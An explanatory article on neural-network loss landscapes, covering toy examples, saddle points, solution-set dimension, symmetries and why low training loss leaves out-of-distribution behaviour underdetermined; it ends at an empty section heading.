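# The loss-landscape view of neural network training, and what a trained network's low loss does and does not show

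## What it means to call training a path through parameter space

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A network for recognising handwritten digits takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a probability for each of the ten digits. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The network's architecture is the layout of the calculation, or which numbers multiply which and in what order, and it normally stays fixed during training. Training adjusts the weights automatically, in many small steps, to find values that make the outputs fit a set of examples.

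The loss-landscape view describes training geometrically. Each weight has its own axis, so a complete setting of the weights is a point in parameter space, which has as many dimensions as there are weights. The height at each point is the loss, which measures how badly the network with those weights does on the data. A training run traces a path from a high point to a low one. Researchers study the shapes of the surface and the path to learn whether the finished network's low loss means it will behave as intended on new inputs, and whether another run would have produced a similar network.

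The number of dimensions varies widely between networks. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) studies, among others, a digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and ten outputs, for a total of 42,200 weights. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses 49 billion of them to process each token. Nobody can draw a surface over 1.6 trillion axes. The familiar pictures of hills and valleys show thin slices of such a surface, and they can mislead.

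### The surface and the rule for moving on it

Write θ for the full list of weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. For a dataset of n examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, the loss is an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

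The architecture (through f), the loss function (through ℓ) and the data together determine the landscape in this formula. Changing any of them changes the loss at the same weights, so strictly speaking, "the loss landscape of a model" is undefined until the data are specified. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the data are fixed and the parameters vary. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the loss to the energy of a physical system, but they add that the comparison is loose because the landscape depends on the data and typically shifts when the training protocol changes.

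To move downhill, training needs the gradient, ∇L(θ). This is a list with one slope per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. Each batch has a slightly different loss surface, so the path jitters. *Tying the Loop* (2026) trained small language models for 10,000 steps per run, using 131,072 tokens per step. The trajectory of such a run is the sequence of 10,000 moves through parameter space.

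Developers now seldom train large models with plain gradient descent. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), among open frontier models that route each token through only a few of many sub-networks, those with disclosed recipes since 2025 mainly use an optimiser named Muon and keep an older one, AdamW, for selected groups of weights. Both optimisers start with the gradient and then rescale or reshape the step. Training still follows a path through parameter space, but theorems about plain gradient descent may not apply to it.

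The path begins at the starting weights, which random initialisation draws from a chosen probability distribution. In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), for example, every weight matrix starts with values drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run. In *Tying the Loop*, the default seed of 42 controls the initial weights, the shuffling of the data and any randomness in the optimiser.

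The endpoint is where the run stops, often because it has completed the planned number of steps. "Endpoint" is a safer word than "minimum" because the run may not have reached a point from which no small move lowers the loss. It might instead stay near a saddle point, where the surface is level to first order but falls in some directions and rises in others. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, presented evidence that the loss can level off while the weights still move a long way through a flat region. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the size of the full gradient, which should shrink towards zero as a run approaches a minimum or a saddle point. It did shrink for a small image classifier and for the language model BERT. For GPT-2 it hardly fell, and on the large image collection ImageNet it grew, though the loss kept improving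 in both cases.

Large models are usually trained more than once. Pretraining is the first and longest run, from a random start, on a broad body of data. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an earlier endpoint and uses different data. For example, the company Mistral offers a version of its Mistral Large 3 model "fine-tuned for instruction tasks". Held-out data are examples of the same kind as the training data, but developers keep them out of training and use them to test the result. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) ranks three pretrained models by their performance on such sets. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source or mixture than the training data, such as photographed house numbers given to a network that trained on scanned handwriting. A low held-out loss is evidence about how a network will perform on new inputs of the same kind as its training data, but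 much weaker evidence about how it will perform on out-of-distribution inputs.

### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input, one output and two weights in a row:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

Suppose the network should return its input unchanged. One training example, input 1 with desired output 1, is enough, and the loss is then ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) use this case in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* to build intuition for larger networks. It is simple enough to work out entirely by hand.

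The slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, and with respect to w₂ it is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁. Both slopes are zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. These points form a curve with two endless branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The loss is exactly zero everywhere on this curve, so the landscape has no single lowest point.

Both slopes are also zero at (0, 0), where the loss is 0.5. Moving to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss to about 0.49, while moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to about 0.51, so the origin is a saddle point. A run that began there would never leave. With very small steps, a run that began anywhere on the line w₂ = −w₁ would converge to the origin. A random starting point has probability zero of landing exactly on that line, which is one modest reason to start at random.

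At (2, 0.1) the product is 0.2, the error is 0.8 and the loss is 0.32. With η = 0.1, one step adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008 to w₁ and 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 to w₂. The new point is (2.008, 0.26), and the loss drops to about 0.11. Nearly all the movement is in w₂, because the slope for each weight is proportional to the size of the other.

This cross-coupling has a consequence that makes the endpoint predictable. As training proceeds, w₁² and w₂² grow at the same rate, so their difference stays constant in the limit of very small steps. (With steps of finite size it drifts: each step multiplies the difference by 1 − η²(1 − w₁w₂)². The step above took it from 3.99 to about 3.96.) A run can therefore move only along the curve on which w₁² − w₂² keeps its starting value, and it stops where that curve meets the valley floor. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation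 Laws in Gradient Flow*, solve for the meeting point. If h is the starting value of w₁² − w₂² and both weights start positive, then

w₁² = (h + √(h² + 4)) / 2, and w₂ = 1/w₁

| Start (w₁, w₂) | Function at the start | w₁² − w₂² | Endpoint | Function at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 0.2x | 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) | x |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.2x | 0.09 | (1.02, 0.98) | x |
| (0.02, 0.01) | 0.0002x | 0.0003 | (1.00, 1.00) | x |

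The first two runs compute the same function as each other at the start and again at the end, although their weights differ throughout. Someone who could see only inputs and outputs could tell the networks apart in between by how fast their outputs changed. The product w₁w₂ changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(1 − w₁w₂), which is nearly ten times as large at the start of the first run as at the start of the second.

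The difference between the two networks still matters after the run, because networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. Suppose both are now fine-tuned to return 2x. The new data change the landscape, so the minimum loss now lies along w₁w₂ = 2. Both networks start with the same loss, but the output of the one at (2.06, 0.49) initially approaches 2x more than twice as fast.

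The third row is closer to practice. If both weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, then in practically every run w₁² − w₂² would be tiny and training would end very near (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The valleys are infinitely long, but training from such starts reaches only two small parts of them. The number of minima in a landscape therefore does not show which of them a given procedure reaches.

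The example lacks the nonlinear steps between layers that give real networks most of their power, but some of its geometry holds for larger networks without those steps. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys proofs that, under squared loss, such networks have infinitely many global minima and saddle points but no other local minima, and that where training ends depends on where it starts. The conservation of w₁² − w₂² is less robust. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a six-layer language model on Shakespeare's text, one character at a time, with 20,000 steps of plain SGD. They tracked counterparts of this difference in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and compared them with the corresponding sums, for which there is no conservation theorem. The differences mostly drifted less than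 the sums, but for one group of weights in two of the layers, this was true only during the first 5,000 steps. In a real run, the starting point constrains the endpoint only loosely, and the exact prediction in the table applies only to the toy example.

### Many parameters for one function, many functions for one loss

The example makes it possible to separate two questions that discussions of loss landscapes easily run together.

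Different parameters can give the same function. Here, the network computes f(x) = x at every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Larger networks have this redundancy too, because of symmetries such as the freedom to reorder the units within a layer. The redundancy doesn't affect present behaviour, since two networks with the same function give the same output on every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

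The other question is whether different functions can give the same training loss. They can, even in the toy network with two weights. The functions 0.2x and 1.8x both have a loss of 0.32, one because its output is too small and the other because its output is too large. Nguyen and Montúfar point out that a change of weights that preserves the function always preserves the loss, but the converse need not hold. In the toy network, the ambiguity disappears at zero loss because the slope must then equal 1. It remains at zero loss in a network flexible enough to fit its training data exactly with more than one function.

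*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) recounts an older experiment in which ordinary networks reached zero training loss on classification problems whose labels were completely random. A network with that much spare capacity can fit the correct labels on its training examples and still give arbitrary answers elsewhere, so solutions that fit well and generalise badly must exist somewhere in the landscape. Most of the research is about whether training ever finds them. That is the question that matters for trust in a trained model, because a developer who sees only the training loss cannot tell which of the functions that share it the model has learned.

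We can't answer either question from distance in parameter space alone. The first two endpoints in the table are about 1.14 apart and compute the same function. The second run began at (0.5, 0.4) and ended only 0.78 away, but its starting point and endpoint compute different functions.

Researchers can answer both questions exactly with mathematics for some networks, mostly small or simplified ones. For the rest, they measure the loss between finished networks and along the training path, change the starting point or the seed, search for low-loss networks without gradient descent, and compare what finished networks compute. These methods differ in how directly their results bear on inputs outside the training data, and so in how much confidence they justify.

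## What mathematics says about how many solutions fit the data

Early researchers worried that training a neural network would never reach a low loss. Gradient descent can settle into a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and stay there even if much better solutions exist elsewhere. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recall that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s converged unreliably, and that their reputation helped push the field towards methods whose loss surface has a single valley. Researchers who later trained larger networks noticed that repeated runs ended with different weights but very similar performance.

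### Why high dimensions favour saddle points

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points were the real obstacle. Their argument concerns critical points, where the gradient is zero. At such a point, the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, has one eigenvalue for each dimension, which gives the curvature in one direction. None of these eigenvalues can be negative at a local minimum. If their signs were independent coin flips, the probability that all were positive would be 1/4 in a network with two weights and below 10⁻³⁰ in one with a hundred.

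In practice, the eigenvalues are not independent, but physicists had reached a similar conclusion for random Gaussian functions of many variables. In those functions, critical points with higher loss have a larger share of directions that lead down. A critical point far above the global minimum is almost certainly a saddle, and nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

Dauphin and colleagues checked whether this holds for neural networks. They trained a small network on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), and located critical points with Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. The share of negative eigenvalues did rise with the loss. But the eigenvalues did not follow the distribution that the random-function theory predicts, and many were near zero. A saddle with many near-zero eigenvalues is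 surrounded by a plateau, where training can slow down so much that it seems stuck in a local minimum.

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the result directly for networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The output of such a network is a sum over the active paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it. To turn this sum into the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet, they assumed that every path has its own independent random input, although in a real network many paths share one. They also assumed that all paths are equally likely to be active, regardless of the input, that most weights are redundant, that the rest are spread evenly through the network, and that the sum of the squared weights is fixed. Under these assumptions,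 the local minima of a large network lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the number outside the band shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

The paper calls its assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, call the assumptions "very strong" and remove only the restriction to ReLU units. In their recent review, Huang and Deng still describe the independence and redundancy assumptions as unverified for practical architectures. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), later researchers mostly gave up deriving an explicit link to spin glasses and instead studied gradient descent on spin-glass-like functions because they were convenient.

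The experiments are more convincing than the derivation. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of between 25 and 500 units on scaled-down images of digits, and the spread of test losses narrowed as the layers widened. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 with 25 units to 0.41 with 500. Some of that fall may be because the training losses became more similar, which left less variation to correlate. Even so, among the wide networks, a slightly lower training loss only weakly predicted a lower test loss.

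None of this rules out bad local minima. Cooper (2020), in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, lists several proofs that nonlinear networks have them, under assumptions mild enough to cover some real networks. Cooper also proves that deep networks have whole families of critical points where the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and the rest are zero. The known theorems on escaping saddles don't apply at these points because they assume a negative eigenvalue. The high-dimensional argument is about what is typical, and it makes low training loss less surprising, but it doesn't establish which low-loss solutions training reaches or how many there are.

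### Counting equations and unknowns

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, answered the second of these questions by counting. Take a network with d parameters and one output, and a training set of n examples, with d larger than n. To fit example i exactly, the weights must satisfy the equation f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ. One equation in d unknowns normally leaves a surface of dimension d − 1, just as one equation in ordinary three-dimensional space leaves a two-dimensional surface. Each further equation normally removes one more dimension. The exact solutions therefore form a set of dimension

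d − n

or d − bn if the network has b outputs, because each example then imposes b equations. The network f(x) = w₂w₁x from the previous section had two weights and one example, and its solutions did form a one-dimensional curve.

The theorem has conditions, and they matter:

- The output must vary smoothly with the weights. ReLU has a corner at zero and does not qualify, but smoothed versions of it do.
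- The loss must reach zero only where every example fits exactly, as squared loss does.
- The result is generic, which means that it can fail for particular labels but that an arbitrarily small change to them restores it. If the toy network had to return 0 for the input 1, its solutions would be the two lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, which cross at the origin and do not form a smooth curve there. With a label of 0.001 the solutions form a smooth curve again.
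- The set may be empty. The network f(x) = (w₁² + w₂²)x has more weights than it needs for one example, but it can never return −1 for the input 1. Cooper proves that solutions exist for layered networks with suitable smooth units, provided the last hidden layer has more units than there are training examples.

The digit classifier mentioned earlier has 42,200 weights and ten outputs. A thousand training images would impose 10,000 equations and, if the theorem's conditions hold, leave a solution set with 32,200 dimensions. The full MNIST training set of 60,000 images would impose 600,000 equations, far more than there are weights, so the count gives no reason to expect an exact solution. Large language models also usually have more equations than weights, because they train on many more tokens than they have parameters. Their training data also contains the same short context followed by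 different tokens, so no setting of the weights could bring their loss to zero. The theorem covers networks with more parameters than equations, and language models need a separate argument.

Where the theorem applies, it also describes the curvature of the surface at a solution, where the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and d − n that are exactly zero. In the toy network at (1, 1), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, with the zero in the direction along the valley floor. The theorem does not show that the set of solutions is connected, and the toy network's curve has two separate branches. For networks wide enough relative to their data, there are proofs that the set is connected. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) still cites Cooper's result as a way to extend its bounds to smooth units.

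### Symmetries multiply parameters, not functions

A large solution set would be harmless if every point in it computed the same function. Some of the points do, because of symmetries.

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, so each trained network with such a layer has about that many equivalent copies elsewhere in parameter space. Researchers who compare networks often try to undo the reordering first. ReLU units add a continuous symmetry. All the weights into a unit can be multiplied by any positive number, and all the weights out of it divided by the same number, without changing what the network computes.

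Language models have further symmetries in their attention layers. Each head in an attention layer compares positions through the product of two matrices, the query and key matrices, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves every comparison unchanged. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, start from a theorem that changes of this kind, together with reordering the heads, account for all the symmetries of a basic attention layer, except for a negligible set of weights. They then show that rotary position encoding, a widely used method for marking token order, removes most of the freedom between queries and keys. It inserts a rotation between the two matrices, so only changes that commute with the rotation still cancel out. For a head of width 128, the number of free directions falls from 16,384 to 128.

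These symmetries account for only a small part of the solution set. With ReLU units, the digit classifier would have 100 directions of rescaling, one for each hidden unit. With most smooth units, it would have none. Reordering the hidden units adds copies of each solution but no dimensions. Fitting a thousand images leaves 32,200 free directions. Unless the network has duplicated or idle units, nearly all of those directions lead to networks that compute different functions but give the same outputs on the thousand images.

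The exception can be important. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) studies networks with more units than the task requires, in an idealised setting with unlimited data. The solutions again form a connected set with many dimensions. In one experiment, all 50 of the ten-unit networks reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and their units fell into groups of duplicates. The data had already fixed the function, so the extra dimensions were only different ways to represent it. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) makes a related criticism of Cooper's count, which is that it describes all the global minima together, whereas generalisation depends on the part of the set that matches the true function everywhere. The dimension of the solution set does not show how large that part is.

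### Two weights that fit the same data and disagree

A small example shows how functions can differ at zero loss. Take a network with two inputs and no hidden layer,

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + b·x₂

and suppose that in all the training data the two inputs are equal, x₁ = x₂ = x, and the desired output is x. The inputs could stand for two cues that always agree, such as an animal's shape and the background it usually appears against. On these data the output is (a + b)x, so every pair of weights with a + b = 1 has zero loss.

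The starting values of a and b determine which of these pairs gradient descent reaches. Because the inputs are always equal, the slope for a is the same as the slope for b, so each step adds the same amount to both and a − b never changes. (Unlike w₁² − w₂² in the earlier example, it stays constant for steps of any size.) The endpoint is the point on the line a + b = 1 where a − b has its starting value.

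| Start (a, b) | a − b | Endpoint | Output for (3, 3) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.6) | 1.6 | (1.3, −0.3) | 3 | 1.3 | −0.3 |

No amount of held-out data of the same kind would distinguish the two networks, because both are exactly right whenever the inputs are equal. One training example with unequal inputs would distinguish them. If the network must also return 1 for (1, 0), then a must be 1 and b must be 0, regardless of the starting point.

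### What a low loss guarantees for a language model

Language models rarely see inputs as cleanly divided as this. Most contexts have some chance of appearing in the training data, but many are very rare. Let p(c) be the frequency of a context c, P(t|c) the true probability that token t comes next, and Q(t|c) the model's probability for it. The expected cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for a language model, is

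Σ_c p(c) Σ_t P(t|c) · (−log Q(t|c))

Since −log Q = −log P + log(P/Q), this splits into two sums:

Σ_c p(c) H(c) + Σ_c p(c) KL(c)

Here H(c) = −Σ_t P(t|c) log P(t|c) is the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is at that point. KL(c) = Σ_t P(t|c) log(P(t|c)/Q(t|c)) is the KL divergence between the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q. It measures how far apart they are and is never negative. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The entropy term does not depend on the model. We call the other term the excess loss, ε.

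Since no term in ε is negative, none can exceed the whole, so p(c)·KL(c) ≤ ε and

KL(c) ≤ ε / p(c)

With an overall excess loss of 0.01 nats, a context that occurs one time in a million could have a divergence of up to 10,000 nats. This limit is too high to matter in practice. If the correct token is certain in such a context and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the divergence is only about 13.8 nats, which adds about 0.000014 nats to the average loss. An excess of 0.01 nats would allow a mistake of that size on about one context in every 1,380.

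*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) uses the same weighting in a proof about classifiers. The proof constructs a classifier that makes its errors where the training data are sparse and data from another source are dense, so its training loss stays low while its loss on the other source can be much higher. A developer also cannot calculate ε from the measured loss, because nobody knows the exact entropy of natural text. Comparing two models on the same data gives only the difference between their values of ε.

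Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that language models are non-identifiable: even with unlimited data, the loss does not determine which model training has produced. They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on strings such as aaabbb, which have equal numbers of a's and b's and no a after a b. A prompt such as abaa has a's after a b and never occurs in the data, so the model's response to it does not affect the loss. The trained model still completed such prompts with equal numbers of each letter in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds, against zero before training. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, which rewarded equal numbers in one model and worked against them in the other. Both reached the same test loss as the ordinary model, but their scores on the prompts that broke the ordering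 rule were very different.

Those two models prove that solutions with equal loss and different behaviour exist, but not that ordinary training would find them, since each took more than ordinary training to reach. The 43.7% is the more interesting number because nothing in the data required it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well.

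Reizinger and colleagues also prove a result about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier work had shown that a perfect model of certain simple artificial data learns in this way. They show that for any ε > 0, however small, some other model lies within ε of the perfect one in KL divergence but gives the wrong answer to a prompt with enough examples. A long, specific prompt is possible but very improbable under the training data, so changing the answer to it barely changes the KL divergence.

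Two networks can also differ internally even when the divergence between their output distributions is small. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that turn an input into a vector and compare it with one vector for each possible output, as language models do at their last step. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, then under a mild condition their input vectors are related by an invertible linear transformation. This need not hold if the probabilities are only nearly equal. To show this, Nielsen and colleagues shuffle the output vectors, move the input vectors to fit, and then lengthen the output vectors. As the output vectors get longer, both models become more certain of the same answers and the divergence between them goes to zero, but their input vectors stay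 as different as before.

### Why broad data still narrows the choice

The bound ε/p describes a worst case in which a model could change its behaviour in one context without changing it in any other. Real networks use the same weights for every context, so a change that worsened predictions in a rare context would often worsen them in similar, common contexts too, which would raise the loss. How often this happens depends on the architecture and the data, which the bound does not take into account.

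Broader data also tightens the bound. The argument works for groups of contexts as well as single ones. If a source makes up a share α of the training mixture, the average divergence on that source is at most ε/α. With ε at 0.01 nats, a source that supplies 10% of the tokens can have an average divergence of at most 0.1 nats, and one that supplies 1% at most 1 nat. A developer worried about a particular kind of input can therefore make the guarantee meaningful by including enough of it. Reizinger and colleagues point out that if every sequence has a positive probability and the divergence is exactly zero, only one distribution remains. Real training meets neither condition, and broad data gives no guarantee for a kind of input that nobody thought to include.

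### Which solution gradient descent provably picks

If many functions fit, much depends on which one the training procedure prefers. For simple models there are exact answers.

Consider a model whose output is linear in its weights, trained with squared loss. Every gradient step is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions that the inputs span. If the steps are small enough for training to converge to an exact fit, that fit is the one nearest to the starting point. Training from zero therefore finds the solution with the smallest norm, or smallest sum of squared weights. This is why (0, 0) led to (0.5, 0.5) in the example above, and (1.3, −0.3) is likewise the nearest solution to (1, −0.6). The solution that training finds may not be the intended function. If the intended function was x₁ alone, the minimum-norm network is wrong by 0.5 on the input (1,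 0).

Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, has no lowest point when a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly. Scaling up the weights of such a classifier always makes it more confident and the loss smaller. With small enough steps, the direction of the weights still converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This limit doesn't depend on the starting point, but training can take a very long time to get near it, and a practical run stops long before the starting point ceases to matter. If the two-input model must classify (1, 1) as positive and (−1, −1) as negative, the difference a − b again stays fixed while a + b grows without limit, so the ratio of a to b approaches 1. From (1, −0.6) with a step size of 0.1, a + b takes about 110,000 steps to reach 10, when the weights are (5.8, 4.2), and about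 2.4 billion steps to reach 20.

Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models. If each weight moves only slightly during training, the network stays close to its first-order approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is linear in θ, although it can be highly nonlinear in x. Training then depends on the neural tangent kernel,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

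which measures how much a gradient step on the example x′ changes the output for x. As the layers become infinitely wide, with the weights scaled in a suitable way, the kernel becomes the same for every random start and stays constant throughout training. Mathematicians can then prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss and calculate the function it ends with. Even here the seed leaves a trace. Two networks with different random starts will agree on the training inputs, but they can differ elsewhere because they began as different functions.

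The toy network f(x) = w₂w₁x shows when the approximation fails. Its kernel for the single training input is w₁² + w₂². In the run that started at (2, 0.1), the kernel rises from 4.01 to 4.46 during training, so a constant kernel is a fair description. It rises almost fivefold in the run from (0.5, 0.4) and about 4,000-fold in the run from (0.02, 0.01). All three networks have the same architecture and end with the same function, and only the scale of their starting weights differs.

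Huang and Deng point out that a large network with a fixed kernel cannot learn new features, meaning internal representations suited to its task, but that practical networks do learn them. Making a network wide does not by itself keep its kernel fixed. If the output layer of a network with N hidden units is divided by N instead of √N, and the learning rate is adjusted to match, the units can change substantially during training even as N goes to infinity.

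The proofs also assume networks much wider than those used in practice. Cooper calls a network very wide if each layer has more units than there are training examples, and extremely wide if the width grows as a power of that number. The proofs that gradient descent finds a global minimum are for extremely wide networks. With a million training examples, even a network that was only very wide would have more than 10¹² weights between two neighbouring layers.

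Changing the optimiser can change the solution too. Suppose x₁ = x, x₂ = 2x and the desired output is again x, so any weights a and b with a + 2b = 1 fit the data. From (0, 0), gradient descent moves b twice as fast as a and ends at (0.2, 0.4). An optimiser that used only the sign of each slope, which is a crude version of what AdamW does, would move both by equal amounts and end at (⅓, ⅓). On the input (1, 0), the two networks return 0.2 and 0.33. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, also gradually reduces the influence of the starting weights. If each step removes a ten-thousandth of every weight, about 37% of the initial difference a − b in the earlier example would remain after 10,000 steps.

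Language model training involves all these departures. The models have finite width and learn features, their developers use Muon or AdamW with weight decay, and training stops well short of zero loss. No theorem yet identifies which function such training will produce.

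## Measurements of the loss between trained networks

Where there is no theorem, researchers can still measure. The simplest measurement needs two settings of the same network's weights, θ_A and θ_B, which might come from two training runs with different seeds. Any weighted average of the two is also a possible setting:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, with t between 0 and 1

As t rises, the point moves in a straight line through parameter space from A to B. At a few dozen values of t, the researcher builds the averaged network, runs it on a dataset and records the loss. The barrier is the largest rise above the average of the two endpoint losses, weighted in the same way:

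B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over t of [L(θ(t)) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B)]

If the barrier is about zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity (a "mode" is a well-trained solution), and they lie in the same basin. The barrier depends on the data used to compute L, so two networks can have no barrier on the training data and a high one on other data.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. With a second hidden unit, the earlier two-weight network computes f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x, and its target is again to return its input. Network A uses only the first unit, with u = v = (1, 0), and network B uses only the second, with u = v = (0, 1). Both return x exactly, so both have zero loss. Halfway between them, all four weights are 0.5, so the network returns 0.5x and the loss is ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

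Swapping the order of the units in B removes the rise in loss between the two networks, because it turns B into A. A curved path between A and B also avoids the rise. If u = v = (cos φ, sin φ) and φ goes from 0° to 90°, then u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ is always 1, so the loss is zero along the whole path.

Two networks can also compute different functions with no barrier between them. In the earlier example with two inputs that always agreed in training, gradient descent reached (0.5, 0.5) from one start and (1.3, −0.3) from another. Every point on the line between them satisfies a + b = 1, so the training barrier is zero. Yet the output for the input (1, 0) changes from 0.5 to 1.3 along that line. The presence or absence of a barrier therefore doesn't prove whether two networks compute the same function. Experiments can only measure how closely barriers and differences in function are correlated in real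 networks.

### The line from start to endpoint

In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the loss along a straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights, to find out whether training has to get past obstacles such as local minima. Their seven models included digit classifiers with several types of unit and an LSTM, an older kind of network for text. On most of the lines, the loss fell smoothly from start to end. The line for a convolutional network trained on colour photographs had one wide, low barrier near the start, and the line for a generative model had a second minimum with high error, which SGD went around.

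The smooth descent is limited evidence about how training proceeds, because researchers can draw the line only after training has found its endpoint, and SGD does not follow it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that finding a good direction is hard even without obstacles. They had also chosen networks that already performed well, and said the smooth descent might occur only for those.

They also measured the loss along one line between two finished networks trained from different seeds. This time the loss rose in the middle. They suspected that the two runs had broken the symmetry at the origin in different ways and that neither solution was better, much as A and B above differ only in which unit performs the computation.

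### What two-dimensional plots leave out

The familiar pictures of hills and valleys add a second direction. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, took a trained network θ*, drew two random directions δ and η, and plotted

L(θ* + αδ + βη)

over a grid of values of α and β. Their best-known pair of plots shows a 56-layer image classifier with and without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. With them the surface is a smooth bowl, and without them it is jagged.

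Such plots need a sensible scale. Because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, the same function can have large or small weights in a given layer. A step of fixed size matters little to large weights and a great deal to small ones, so the same function can look flat or sharp. Li and colleagues corrected for this with filter normalisation. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one unit (or one channel in a convolutional layer), and they rescaled each filter in the random direction to the length of the network's own filter:

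d_ij ← (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) · ‖θ_ij‖

where i is the layer and j the filter. They showed the need for it by training a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images and again with batches of 8,192. On the line between the two solutions, the small-batch network sat in a wide valley and the large-batch one in a narrow valley. When they turned on weight decay, the picture reversed, although the small-batch network still had the lower test error. The difference had come from the size of the weights. With filter normalisation the plots differed much less, and the flatter one belonged to the network that generalised better. (Whether flatness causes good generalisation is a separate dispute.)

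Even a well-scaled plot shows only two directions out of millions. The curvature in a random slice is a weighted average of the curvatures of the full surface, so if the plot curves downwards somewhere, the full surface does too, but a plot that curves only upwards can still hide downward curvature in other directions. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the surface curves upwards by 0.01 in nearly every direction but downwards by 1 in ten of them. The average curvature is still about 0.01, so a random slice would almost certainly look like a valley, though the point is a saddle. To check for hidden saddles, Li and colleagues computed the most negative and most positive eigenvalues of the Hessian across their plots. In one smooth-looking plot, the most negative eigenvalue stayed below 1% of the most positive in magnitude over a large region.

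That check covers only the area around a single network. Plots along random directions can show the loss around one solution but not how separate solutions relate, because a random plane through one solution will almost never pass near another. In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to any given direction. With a million weights, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.0008. For the same reason, a training run projected onto random directions hardly seems to move.

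### Curved paths between separate runs

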